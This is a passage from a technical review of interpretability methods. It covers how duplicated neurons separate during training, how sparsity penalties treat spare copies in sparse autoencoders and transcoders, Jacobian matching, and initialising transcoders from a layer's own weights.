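ReLU has no curvature except at its threshold, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. If both copies are active on an input, the terms in ε cancel exactly. If both are inactive, they contribute nothing. The pair's output differs from the original's only on inputs close enough to the threshold that one copy is active and the other isn't, so only these inputs affect whether this kind of separation helps. Suppose the original's input is 0.1 and the separation shifts it to 0.4 in one copy and −0.2 in the other. The copies' average activation is then 0.2, while the original's was 0.1.

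A finite dataset may contain no such inputs. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that if no training input lies exactly on the threshold, the copies can separate by some small distance in any direction without changing the output on the training data. Within that distance, the loss on the training data is therefore the same in every direction.

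This applies only while the copies' outgoing weights remain proportional to the original's. Let p = w₁ − w₂ be the difference between the copies' incoming weights and r = a₁ − a₂ the difference between their outgoing weights. If both differences are small and the averages stay fixed, the pair adds a further term ½ r φ′(w·x)(p·x) to the output, and the loss changes by

½ rᵀFp,  where F = E[δ φ′(w·x) xᵀ]

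The matrix F depends on the slope of φ, so every input that activates a ReLU neuron contributes to it. Reversing r reverses the sign of the change. So whenever F isn't zero, some combination of r and p lowers the loss, provided r is large enough compared with p to outweigh any increase in the loss from S.

In a layer with one output, F is zero once the neuron's own gradient has vanished. With several outputs, the gradient can vanish while F stays nonzero because of errors in output directions that the neuron doesn't write to. The copies can reduce those errors if their input and output weights diverge at the same time. For a ReLU neuron, this adds a term to the layer's output that is linear in the input and switches on when the original neuron would have been active. At this stage, each copy still does about half of the original's job rather than taking over a distinct part of it, and the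 difference between the copies produces the new term.

### Saddle points and stable duplicates

A critical point of the loss is a set of weights at which every gradient is zero. It may be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that copying a neuron turns a critical point of a small network into a line of critical points in the larger one. Such results are called embedding principles because the small network's solutions reappear in the larger one. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) studies what happens on and near these lines.

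Each point on the line corresponds to one way of sharing the outgoing weight. If one copy has a share γ and the other 1 − γ, and their weighted average stays fixed, separating them changes the loss by

½ γ(1 − γ) pᵀSp

The product γ(1 − γ) is positive when both shares are positive and negative when one is negative. Suppose the network has a single output and all the eigenvalues of S are positive. Copies with positive shares are then stable. But if an outgoing weight of 6 is split into 10 and −4, the product is −10/9 and separating the copies lowers the loss. If S has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the point is a saddle for any two nonzero shares.

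*Steepest Neural Architecture Descent* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses this sign change to improve the method of Liu and colleagues, which stops when no neuron's splitting matrix has a negative eigenvalue. If shares can be negative, some split lowers the loss unless every splitting matrix is zero. So whether duplicates are stable can depend on how the outgoing weights were shared.

Stable duplicates do occur in very small networks. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five neurons with no biases and one output, starting from random weights. In 10% to 30% of the runs, at least two neurons ended with the same incoming weights. Adding biases removed almost all of these stable regions. With several outputs, the matrix F can also make copies unstable. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if F isn't zero, copying a neuron at a minimum produces a saddle point. This holds for ReLU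 when no input lies on the threshold, and for smooth activations under a mild condition on S. Exact copies are thus usually unstable in a realistic layer that still makes errors, but training can't leave the saddle until something makes the copies differ.

Neurons can also become more alike during training without being redundant. Martinelli and colleagues often found pairs whose incoming weights converged while their outgoing weights grew in opposite directions, such as 100 and −94. In the limit, such a pair computes

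c φ(w·x) + (v·x) φ′(w·x)

where c is the sum of the two outgoing weights and v is a direction set by the small remaining difference between the incoming weights. The second term has the same form as the new term that separating copies produce, a linear function of the input gated by φ′. Two units with almost identical incoming weights may therefore be doing something together that one unit couldn't do. Comparing only their incoming weights would make one of them look like a spare copy. Martinelli and colleagues found these pairs in small regression networks and expect them in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

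### Separating copies in a growing language model

Yu and colleagues compared ways of separating copies in a much larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.5 billion were active on any token. Each layer had 64 MLPs, called experts, and a router that sent each token to eight of them. After training the model on 100 billion tokens, they doubled the width of every expert from 512 neurons to 1,024 and trained on another 100 billion tokens.

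SPARKLING starts from copies with halved outgoing weights and makes the optimizer treat the old and new neurons differently. The old neurons keep their running averages of past gradients, while the new ones start with averages of zero. The new neurons also get a temporary increase in learning rate, which peaks at 1.3 times the current rate after 250 steps. The copies therefore take different steps, even though they compute the same thing and have the same gradients at the moment of expansion.

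| How the wider model was made | Final loss | Average score on 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, no remedy | 2.3276 | 58.96 |
| Opposite perturbations | 2.3256 | 58.93 |
| Random uneven shares | 2.3234 | 58.34 |
| Shares of one third and two thirds | 2.3180 | 59.75 |
| SPARKLING | 2.3153 | 60.30 |
| Training from scratch at full width | 2.3096 | 59.64 |
| Small model, never widened | 2.3673 | 57.26 |

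Opposite perturbations barely helped, even though they break the tie immediately. A fixed uneven split achieved most of SPARKLING's improvement in loss, even with AdamW, a version of Adam that evens out the difference in speed. This could be because the outgoing vectors turn, as described above, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that. SPARKLING came closest to the loss of the model trained from scratch and scored higher on the tasks, using 20% less computation.

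A separate comparison gives better evidence that symmetry was the problem. Yu and colleagues also created new neurons by copying only the outgoing weights and setting the incoming ones to zero or to random values. Adding the unequal optimizer treatment lowered the final loss by 0.0003 with zero values and 0.0006 with random ones, compared with 0.0123 for full copies. The treatment therefore made a substantial difference only where there were copies to separate. With it, full copies reached a loss of 2.3153, about the same as the zero-initialized version's 2.3154.

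The result for copies with no remedy is harder to explain. A perfectly symmetric network can't represent anything the small model couldn't, yet the network with no remedy closed about 69% of the loss gap between the small model and the wide model trained from scratch. Some copies may have separated anyway, perhaps because of rounding differences in parallel computation. The widening may also have helped by changing the effective learning rates. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the distance between the copies, not just the final losses. Learning rates do seem to matter, since temporarily raising the rate for all weights, old and new, gave a loss of 2.3193.

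SPARKLING's advantage in loss was also much smaller in an ordinary model without experts, where it reached 2.4801 and a naive expansion reached 2.4809. SPARKLING's average task score was still 1.8 points higher.

Developers can also start a mixture-of-experts model by making every expert a copy of one trained MLP. The copies then diverge because the router sends them different tokens, which produce different gradients. If the router starts with random weights, the initial assignment of tokens to experts is random, but what each expert learns depends on the content of the tokens it receives. The SPARKLING runs don't show how far such experts diverge, because the 64 experts were already distinct before Yu and colleagues widened them.

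### What the data determine and what the noise determines

Near the point where two equal copies separate, their gradients show how a small initial difference develops. If the outgoing weights stay equal, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the difference p to

p − (η/2) Sp

The part of p along an eigenvector of S with a negative eigenvalue grows at each step, and the part along one with a positive eigenvalue shrinks. The data determine S, and so determine which directions grow and how quickly. The noise determines the initial size of each part and which copy moves in which direction.

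The initial noise matters less the longer this growth continues. Suppose the difference between the copies grows by 2% per step in one direction and by 1% in another. After 100 steps, the ratio of the first component to the second has grown by a factor of about 2.7, so the second could still be larger if the noise initially favoured it. After 500 steps, the factor is about 138. In practice, S also changes during training, and the copies may soon be too far apart for this approximation to hold.

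With more than two copies, the data leave more undetermined. Suppose that copy j has a share sⱼ of the outgoing weights and a displacement εvⱼ, and that the displacements average to zero when weighted by the shares. The second-order change in the loss is then

(ε²/2) Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼᵀSvⱼ

which depends on the displacements only through the matrix Σⱼ sⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ, their covariance. Different arrangements can have the same covariance. In two dimensions, four equal copies displaced along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same covariance as four displaced along those directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both arrangements change the loss equally at this order, although no copy in one has moved in the same direction as any copy in the other. Someone who interpreted the copies one by one could describe two different sets of features, and the data would favour neither. Larger separations bring in higher-order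 terms, which may favour one arrangement.

A transcoder that starts as an exact copy of an MLP layer is an extreme case because it has no reconstruction error. The error signal is zero on every input, so S and F are zero too. Fukumizu and colleagues point out that copying neurons in a network with zero error gives another global minimum, never a saddle point. Small noise on the copies creates some error, and training can remove most of it by correcting their average. The remaining differences between copies affect the output only at second order, and the squared error only at fourth order. Halving these differences would make an already small error 16 times smaller, so the reconstruction loss does little to bring the copies back together and nothing to make their differences meaningful. Any stronger force on them must come from another part of the training objective, such as the sparsity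 penalty.

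## What does training for sparsity do with spare copies?

Two exact copies of a feature reconstruct a layer's output no better than one, so only the sparsity penalty can make keeping both raise the loss. Some penalties are the same for two half-strength copies as for the original, and both copies can remain. Other penalties are higher for two copies, and training can then lower the loss by turning one off, which leaves the original feature, or by dividing the inputs so that only one copy is active at a time. Such a division can reduce the reconstruction error even when it is meaningless, and the resulting features look different from one another.

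### What a second copy costs

A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, or the length of what it adds to the output. Suppose two copies replace a feature, each with the same encoder and half the decoder vector. Each makes half the original contribution, and the output stays the same. The penalties then compare as follows:

| Original contribution | Decoder-weighted L1: one feature, two copies | L0: one feature, two copies | Tanh with constant 4: one feature, two copies |
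|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0.197, 0.199 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 0.96, 1.52 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.00, 2.00 |

The decoder-weighted L1 penalty is the sum of the copies' contributions, so it is the same whether the total is split into two halves, into shares of 90% and 10%, or into 25 equal parts. The rest of the loss is also the same for each split, so the starting weights and the noise in training determine which one results.

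L1 does rule out some of the other splits that preserve a layer's function. Splitting an outgoing weight of 6 into 10 and −4 raises the penalty from 6 to 14. Splitting the outgoing vector (6, 3) into (6, 0) and (0, 3) raises it from 6.7 to 9. The penalty is lowest when all the copies write in the same direction.

L1 also weakly discourages the copies' incoming weights from separating. When a ReLU feature's input of 0.1 becomes 0.4 in one copy and −0.2 in the other, as in the earlier example, the pair's contribution and its penalty both double. The penalty doesn't change on inputs where both copies are active or both are inactive. A separation therefore lasts only if it reduces the reconstruction error by enough to offset the added penalty.

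The L1 penalty always creates some error to reduce. If one feature or several copies of it should contribute t to the output, and their total contribution is s, the loss (t − s)² + λs is lowest at s = t − λ/2. So a transcoder that starts as an exact copy of a layer has no error signal at first, but gets one once the penalty is switched on.

### Versions of the L1 penalty

The sparsity penalty in the original transcoder loss of Dunefsky and colleagues sums the activations without multiplying them by decoder length. Two copies with halved decoders each keep the full activation, so the penalty doubles. This does little to discourage copies, because halving each copy's encoder and bias instead of its decoder gives the same output with the original penalty.

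Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder vector at length one. Splitting a feature into two equal copies then requires halving the activations, so the sparsity penalty is again the same for one feature or two. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that this version and the decoder-weighted version have the same best solutions, up to a rescaling of the features.

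The two penalties can still behave differently in training. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, reports that with large dictionaries, the unit-length setup often produced many dead features or many nearly identical ones. Anthropic's researchers then switched to decoder weighting, which they considered their most important change, and less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. They changed other things at the same time and didn't test each one separately. But if both penalties have the same optima, the earlier duplicates probably came from how training went rather than from the objective.

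### L0, TopK and tanh

Under L0, a second active copy adds one to the penalty, however small its contribution. Under TopK, it takes up one of the k places. Suppose k is 50 and every neuron exists in 25 exact copies. Copies have equal activations, so they are next to each other in the ranking, and the copies of just two neurons fill all 50 places.

The tanh penalty is a smooth compromise:

penalty = λ Σⱼ tanh(c zⱼ‖dⱼ‖)

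The tanh penalty is nearly proportional to the contribution when the contribution is small, like L1, and levels off at λ per active feature when it is large, like L0. With c = 4, and leaving out the common factor λ, the penalty on a contribution of 0.5 is tanh(2) = 0.96 if one feature carries it and 2 tanh(1) = 1.52 if two features carry half each.

Anthropic's researchers first tried a tanh penalty because L1 shrinks strong activations. In the February 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, they reported that it improved the tradeoff between L0 and the language model's performance but made the features much harder to interpret. Many features were active very often, the most frequent on more than 10% of inputs, and changing the penalty's parameters didn't fix this. They set the method aside, but by the January 2025 edition it was part of their standard recipe, with c = 4, decoder weighting and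 JumpReLU thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues also used a tanh penalty for their cross-layer transcoders.

With that recipe, tanh is closer to L0 than it appears in the middle row of the table. The recipe scales the data so that the average input vector has length √n, where n is its number of entries. This length is about 51 for an SAE on vectors with 2,560 entries. If 50 perpendicular features of equal size made up such a vector, each would contribute about 7, which is far into the flat part of the tanh curve. Splitting a typical feature would then almost exactly double its penalty, and only weak features could have duplicates that add little to the penalty.

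The recipe also raises λ gradually from zero to its final value over the entire training run. The penalty therefore has very little effect on the copies early on, when only noise or reconstruction error separates them.

### Silence or division

A tanh penalty tends to eliminate one of two similar copies. Suppose their contributions are 0.26 and 0.24. The slope of tanh(4s) is about 1.58 at the first value and 1.78 at the second, so the penalty pushes the weaker copy down harder. The reconstruction loss depends only on the sum, so it pushes both back up equally. The gap therefore widens until the weaker copy contributes nothing. Exactly equal copies would shrink together because their gradients are equal, but any small difference is enough to make them diverge.

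Noise determines which copy stays active, but this hardly matters for interpretation. The active copy has the same function as the original feature, and a researcher can discard the inactive one.

TopK can instead divide the inputs between the copies. Suppose noise has given two copies the incoming weights w + εv and w − εv, and only one of the k places is left for them. The first copy has the larger activation when v·x is positive, and the second when it is negative. Only the active copy receives an update, so each adjusts to the inputs on which it is active, much as cluster centres move towards their members. Each copy must also now produce the whole output alone, so its halved decoder grows back to about its original length. The noise direction v sets the initial boundary between the two groups of inputs, and training moves it only as far as doing so reduces the reconstruction error.

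Methods that prevent dead features make copies more likely to divide the inputs between them. In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic described the L1 penalty as killing features before they learn a useful direction. The 2025 recipe adds a small penalty on inactive features, which gives them a gradient, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead features. A copy that would otherwise have stayed inactive can then become active again and take over some of the inputs.

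### Why a meaningless division can reduce error

Suppose a feature is active on a group of inputs whose outputs all extend 5 units along its decoder vector. The outputs also scatter in two directions perpendicular to that vector, as a round Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction. The feature can only produce multiples of its decoder vector, so it misses all of the scatter, and the average squared error is 2.

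Two features can split the cloud in half along any straight line through its centre, with each feature covering one half. The centre of each half is √(2/π), or about 0.8, from the line. If each feature's decoder points to the centre of its half, the error falls to 2 − 2/π, or about 1.36. Each input still activates only one feature, so L0 doesn't change. The decoder-weighted L1 penalty rises only from 5 to 5.06.

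The cloud is round, so a cut at any other angle would reduce the error by the same amount. The two features would be active on different examples, and a researcher might find a plausible description for each, but a different cut would have led to different descriptions. This is an ideal case, since a real encoder may not be able to separate the halves cleanly. Still, any division that separates the outputs even roughly reduces the error.

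If the cloud is longer in one direction, cutting it across that direction reduces the error most. Different training runs may then find the same division, even though the inputs form one continuous group. Finding the same feature in several runs is therefore evidence that the data shaped it, but not that it represents a separate thing.

L1 gives a second incentive to use spare features. Two perpendicular contributions of length 1 have a total penalty of 2, but a single feature that writes their sum has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The exact reconstruction of any vector with the smallest penalty uses one feature pointing straight at it, because contributions that add up to a vector can't have a total length less than the vector's own. Dorrell shows that as a dictionary grows, its best solution divides the data into finer and finer categories, until every ray of data (all the positive multiples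 of one vector) has its own feature. The proof covers dictionaries far wider than any practical one, but it means that under L1 the finest possible division is the best one, whatever the network's own units are.

The blog post *Broken Latents* shows several of these outcomes in one small SAE. The data contained four perpendicular features, each present 20% of the time with size 1, and the SAE had eight features and an L1 penalty. After training, two of the four spare features were dead and one was a duplicate. The fourth was active when true features 0 and 1 occurred together, and the SAE's separate features for 0 and 1 were inactive in those cases.

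For this to work, the feature for property 0 has to detect "0 without 1" but write only property 0, so its encoder and decoder must differ. When the post's SAE had to use the same vectors for both, it learned the four true features and left all four spares dead. Transcoders generally can't use this fix, because the encoder reads the layer's input, the decoder writes the layer's output, and the two need not point in the same direction.

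### Two Gaussians and a split attribute

Training for sparsity may also favour many arbitrary features over one that captures something real. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) constructs an example from two equally common groups of points in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The points in each group scatter around its centre with variance 1 in every direction, and the groups overlap by less than 5%.

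The natural description has two features, one for each group. To favor this solution, Makelov and colleagues fixed the decoders along μ and −μ and searched for the encoder scale and bias with the lowest loss at each strength of the L1 penalty. An SAE trained with only two features found approximately this solution when the L1 coefficient was between 1 and 3.

The two-feature SAE was compared with an untrained SAE that had 1,000 features. The untrained SAE's encoder directions were drawn at random from the same distribution as the data, its decoders used the same directions, every feature had the same bias, and only one overall scale was tuned. This random SAE had a lower total loss at every penalty strength tested, up to the point where the two-feature SAE was active on less than 2% of the points. The random SAE wasn't fitted to any training set, so the result doesn't come from overfitting,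 and more data wouldn't change it. Trained SAEs with many features also ended up with many active features.

This is because the two-feature solution can't reproduce any of the data perpendicular to μ, which accounts for 99 of a data point's average squared length of 104. A thousand random directions can reproduce some of it, because a few of them happen to line up with any given point's scatter. The random features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the direction that separates the groups. The scatter has no preferred directions, so another random set of directions should do about as well.

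This example shows that the standard loss can be lower for arbitrary features than for meaningful ones. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the example contains far more scatter than structure, and a network's activations may have structure in many more directions.

Makelov and colleagues built the example to explain something they had seen in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One attribute of such a sentence is whether the correct name comes first or second, and two features are enough to represent it. They had built a dictionary with two such features by hand, by averaging activations, and could switch the attribute by exchanging one feature for the other.

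Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on one attention head's query vectors, which determine which earlier words the head draws on. These SAEs consistently split the attribute into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small subset of the sentences that shared a value of the attribute. These subsets hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them. Editing the attribute also required changing more features with the SAEs than with the handmade dictionary.

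The SAEs could have used these features to represent which name occurs twice ("John" in the example), which the same vectors also encode. In a search over training settings that included SAEs with up to 8,192 features, at most 22 of the dataset's 216 names had a recognisable feature of this kind. The vectors for repeated names are slightly shorter than those for the names the model should predict, and shrinking the vectors for the names to be predicted made more repeated-name features appear. Training favours features that reduce the most error relative to the sparsity penalty they add, and here those features divided a two-valued attribute more finely.

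The features resembled each other across random seeds and training datasets more than chance would predict, so the split wasn't pure noise. As with the elongated cloud, this resemblance could reflect the shape of the data even if there aren't ten distinct things to find. Makelov and colleagues allow that the SAE may not have failed, because the attribute might not be part of the best sparse description of these activations.

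### Mechanistic faithfulness in a toy model

An SAE with too many features may still describe activations correctly. A transcoder must also be mechanistically faithful, because researchers use it to explain a computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of an unfaithful transcoder. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all its claims.

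The layer in this example computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Its true mechanism is therefore two ReLU neurons per entry, and no entry affects any other. In the training data, each entry is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly the original neurons. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder used its extra capacity for duplicates and was messier in general, as expected from a penalty that is no larger for two copies than for one.

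Olah then made one input much more common than the rest, the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature of the form

p ReLU(κ p·x − b)

which is active on p and writes p. The features for the first three entries also changed, so that they were no longer active on p. The original layer treats p like any other input. The transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

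Training favors the new feature because it is sparser. The true mechanism uses three features on p, each contributing 1, while the new feature does the same job alone, contributing √3. This lowers the L0 penalty from 3 to 1, the L1 penalty from 3 to 1.73, and a tanh penalty with constant 4 from about 3 to about 1. The tanh penalty therefore discourages duplicates but does not protect against this kind of feature.

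Weights that work this way can give wrong outputs on other inputs. Let κ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose the feature for the first entry has the encoder (1, −½, −½), with the same pattern for the second and third. On p, these three features have an input of zero and the new feature has activation 1, so the output is correct. The output is also correct on (0.8, 0, 0). But on (0.8, 0.8, 0), the first two features have activation 0.4 each and the new feature is inactive, so the output is (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.8, 0). If two nonzero entries rarely occur together, this error adds little to the training loss.

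Such a feature appears only if the transcoder's training data contains a repeated point and the training rewards sparse activations. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product controlled whether the feature appeared, so more repetition could make up for a weaker penalty. Neither condition depends on the layer. A real language model probably does memorise some common passages, and a feature for one of those would be correct, but one can't tell from the feature alone whether the model has memorised the passage or only the transcoder has.

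Dorrell found a related dependence on data in real SAEs. The SAEs satisfied the mathematical conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly failed them on less similar data.

### Matching the Jacobian

The original layer and the transcoder give the same output on p, but they respond differently to small changes in it. The matrix of these responses is the Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one output entry changes with one input entry. For the first three entries at p, the absolute-value layer has the Jacobian

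1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

since each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder with the weights above has

1 1 1
1 1 1
1 1 1

because only the new feature is active, and it responds to all three entries and writes to all three.

For any ReLU layer, the Jacobian at an input is the sum of aᵢwᵢᵀ over the active neurons, where aᵢ and wᵢ are the vectors of neuron i's outgoing and incoming weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian as a natural standard form for the layer's weights, which also shows which neurons are active together.

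Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries, or 6 in the example. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries per token, too many to compute throughout training. But multiplying the difference by a random vector and squaring the length of the result gives the same value on average, up to a constant, and costs little more than an ordinary training step. In the toy model, adding this penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated.

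The penalty has no effect on exact copies, because two half-strength copies add up to the same matrix as the original. It also doesn't separate copies from near-copies if their differences cancel and both are active, since ½a(w + εv)ᵀ + ½a(w − εv)ᵀ = awᵀ. It does matter when copies divide the inputs between them. Where only one neuron is active in the original layer, a feature that is active alone can match the Jacobian only if it has that neuron's encoder and decoder directions, so tilting each decoder towards one half of the outputs would raise the penalty. In a real layer, thousands of neurons are active at once, and a few dozen features can't match the sum of all their matrices, so it is less clear which divisions the penalty would prevent.

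A transcoder can also evade the penalty. Olah compares this to gradient masking, in which a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks learns to manipulate its gradients instead of becoming robust. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active and still have a large effect on the Jacobian. For example, a feature with an encoder of length 10, a decoder of length 1 and an activation of 0.001 on p changes the output by 0.001 and adds 0.001 to the L1 penalty, but it adds a matrix of size 10 to the Jacobian. A few such features could correct the Jacobian at p while the memorising feature still produced the output.

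This is possible because L1 penalises a feature in proportion to its activation, whereas L0 would count each of these features in full. Olah found that a tanh penalty helped significantly. But with constant 4, a contribution of 0.001 still adds only 0.004 to the penalty, so tanh reduces the problem without eliminating it. Olah also suggests penalising each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder times the length of its decoder. That would penalise the corrective features heavily, but one feature and two half-strength copies would again receive the same total penalty.

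Jacobian matching has not become standard practice. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it as a proposed solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a public transcoder and its layer and measured a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

It is also unclear how closely a transcoder's Jacobian should match the original layer's. Olah expects superposition to blur the layer's Jacobian. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature makes the layer respond strongly in one direction and weakly in nine others. The nine weak responses would be side effects, and a good transcoder should leave them out. This argument assumes that the feature is the unit of computation and the neurons only carry it. If the neurons are the units, the weak responses are part of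 the mechanism, and a transcoder that leaves them out is less faithful.

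## How can a replacement model be started from the neurons it replaces?

Most transcoders start from random weights, so training has to relearn a computation that the layer's own weights already specify. Guy Dar's *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* proposes starting from those weights instead. The method, "Expansion Initialization", duplicates each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights until there are enough units, rescales them to compensate for the duplicates, and adds random noise to break the symmetry. A researcher would then train the result as a transcoder in the usual way. Dar has tested none of this and describes the post as a project proposal.

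Starting a transcoder from copies of a layer's ReLU neurons is Net2WiderNet with a new training objective. If the rescaling applies only to the outgoing weights, the transcoder initially computes the same function as the layer, apart from the added noise. But each copy starts out as active as its original neuron, so training still has to make the transcoder sparse.

### Do the weights contain the features?

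Dar argues that the weights must contain the information that interpretability researchers want, because every output of the layer is a combination of its small set of outgoing vectors. Dar considers it possible that the weights alone would be enough, but expects that data will be needed to show how the weights interact.

The weights determine what the layer computes, but this doesn't mean that each feature is close to one neuron. Requiring an output to be a combination of the neurons' outgoing vectors is also a weak restriction. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 outgoing vectors with 2,560 entries each, so almost certainly every possible output is some combination of them.

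Copied neurons give a better start when fewer of them share each feature. Suppose a feature's encoder direction is an equal mixture of m perpendicular neuron directions. Its cosine similarity with each is 1/√m, which is 0.32 for ten neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. The closest of 262,144 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09 with the feature. Copied neurons are therefore a much better start than random weights if about ten neurons share each feature, but hardly better if a hundred do.

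Dar's comparison is with a method that starts SAE features from data points, on the theory that each data point is already a mixture of the features. Dar cites a speedup of about 10% for one version. OSU NLP Group's *datapoint init* describes a common recipe, which subtracts the data's mean μ from a random data point x and blends the result with a random vector r:

w = p (x − μ) + (1 − p) r

Anthropic suggests p = 0.8 for SAEs. Each feature then starts out strongly active on some inputs, so it receives gradients early. Dar expects weights to work better than data points, because data points are correlated and a sample may miss many features. A layer has a limited number of neurons, and its activation function already encourages some sparsity.

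### Starting a parameter decomposition

Dar is mainly interested in a different kind of replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025. SPD splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. A small network uses the input to set a gate between 0 and 1 for each piece. Training requires the pieces to sum to the original matrix, whereas a transcoder only has to match the layer's outputs. It also requires as few gates as possible to be open on any input.

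Dar noticed that a gated MLP already has this form if its activation function is SiLU, which multiplies a number z by the sigmoid σ(z). The layer's output is then

y = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ·x) · aᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

where gᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are neuron i's gate, up and outgoing vectors. The sigmoid acts as the gate, and the rest of the term is a fixed piece. If every gate were fully open, the sum would be a bilinear layer, which multiplies linear functions of the input in pairs and has no other nonlinearity. The gated MLP is therefore a decomposition of that bilinear layer, and its pieces sum to it exactly.

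The sigmoid gates are not very sparse. They are 88% open at a gate value of 2, half open at zero and still 12% open at −2. Dar plans to widen the MLP with noisy duplicates and then apply SPD's training, hoping this will make the gates sparser and separate the features.

This decomposes a bilinear layer that the model doesn't contain. Dar acknowledges that researchers would have to decide whether this change of target is acceptable, and notes that whether the pieces sum to the original depends on how they write the layer's weights.

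The requirement that the pieces sum to the original also does little to determine how copies should differ, because opposite differences cancel, as they do in Jacobian matching. Two copies that each have half the outgoing vector, with gate vectors g + v and g − v, meet the requirement for any v, however large. Only the sparsity requirement and matching the model's behaviour can guide the choice of v.

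Dar's *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc"* describes another idea, from Ariel Bereslavsky, that uses the original neurons throughout training. Each copy has a known source neuron, so training could update a copy only on inputs where its source is active, or is among the k most active neurons. This would tie each neuron's copies to the inputs that the neuron responds to, but it wouldn't separate those copies from one another, because they would all be updated on the same inputs.

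### Copying the outgoing weights

OpenMOSS, a research group that publishes tools for training sparse dictionaries, recommends a setting called `initialize_tc_with_mlp` in its documentation page *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*. This setting initializes the transcoder's decoder weights from the weights of the MLP layer. The aim is a better starting point, not an exact expansion. A second setting tries different scales for the encoder and decoder weights and keeps the one with the lowest initial error.

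OpenMOSS say the result approximates the layer well and converges faster, but they report no measurements. Copying the decoder alone would not give a good approximation, because the decoder determines what each feature writes and the encoder determines when. With random encoders, the features would write the right vectors on the wrong inputs, and the search for the best scale would probably shrink their contribution to almost nothing. Such a transcoder could still learn faster, because it would only have to learn when to use each vector.

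### One direction for a gated neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead copied the incoming weights. They first had to find a single direction that could represent each neuron, because the gated neurons in their models have two incoming vectors each and a transcoder feature has only one.

When the gate value is large, the activation function barely changes it, and the neuron's activation is close to the product (g·x)(u·x). The gradient of this product with respect to the input is

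(u·x) g + (g·x) u

If the gate and up values are positive and about equal, the gradient points along g + u. If the gate value is positive and the up value is equally negative, the activation is negative, and moving the input along g − u makes it more negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two, one for each sign of its activation, which gives 20,480 signed neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. They checked the approximation on 300 neurons from three layers. At high activations, the average gradient was close to the predicted directions, and the two signs were about equally common.

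A single ReLU feature can still only approximate such a neuron. Suppose the gate and up values are 2 and 2 on one input, 3 and 1 on a second, and 4 and 0 on a third. The products are 4, 3 and 0, but a feature with encoder g + u gets an input of 4 each time. Also, doubling the input vector doubles the feature's input but quadruples the product.

Spare copies could reduce this second error. Several features with the same direction but different thresholds can approximate a curve with straight segments, because more of them activate as the input gets stronger. The copies would then need inputs of different strengths to activate, even if the neuron had only one meaning. This solution conflicts with sparsity, because strong inputs would activate several copies at once.

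### What neuron initialization preserves

Shabalin and Piotrowski call their method neuron initialization. Each encoder vector starts as the direction of a randomly chosen signed neuron, plus 10% Gaussian noise. Every decoder vector starts at zero. Training is otherwise standard.

If the noise vector is a tenth as long as the neuron's direction, a copy starts with a cosine similarity of about 0.995 to its source and about 0.99 to another copy of the same source. The transcoder therefore starts with almost exactly the directions that the layer reads, but it doesn't compute the layer's function. With all decoders at zero, its output is the same constant on every input, and the FVU is 1 at best. Network morphisms can also add neurons with outgoing weights of zero, but they preserve the network's function because the original neurons remain. The transcoder replaces the original neurons, so its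 output can't vary with the input until the decoders have grown.

The zero decoders also determine what happens first. A feature's encoder affects the loss only through its decoder, so the encoder's gradient is zero as long as the decoder is zero. Only the decoders move in the first step. Under plain gradient descent, the decoder of feature j moves in the direction of

E[zⱼ(x) (y − b)]

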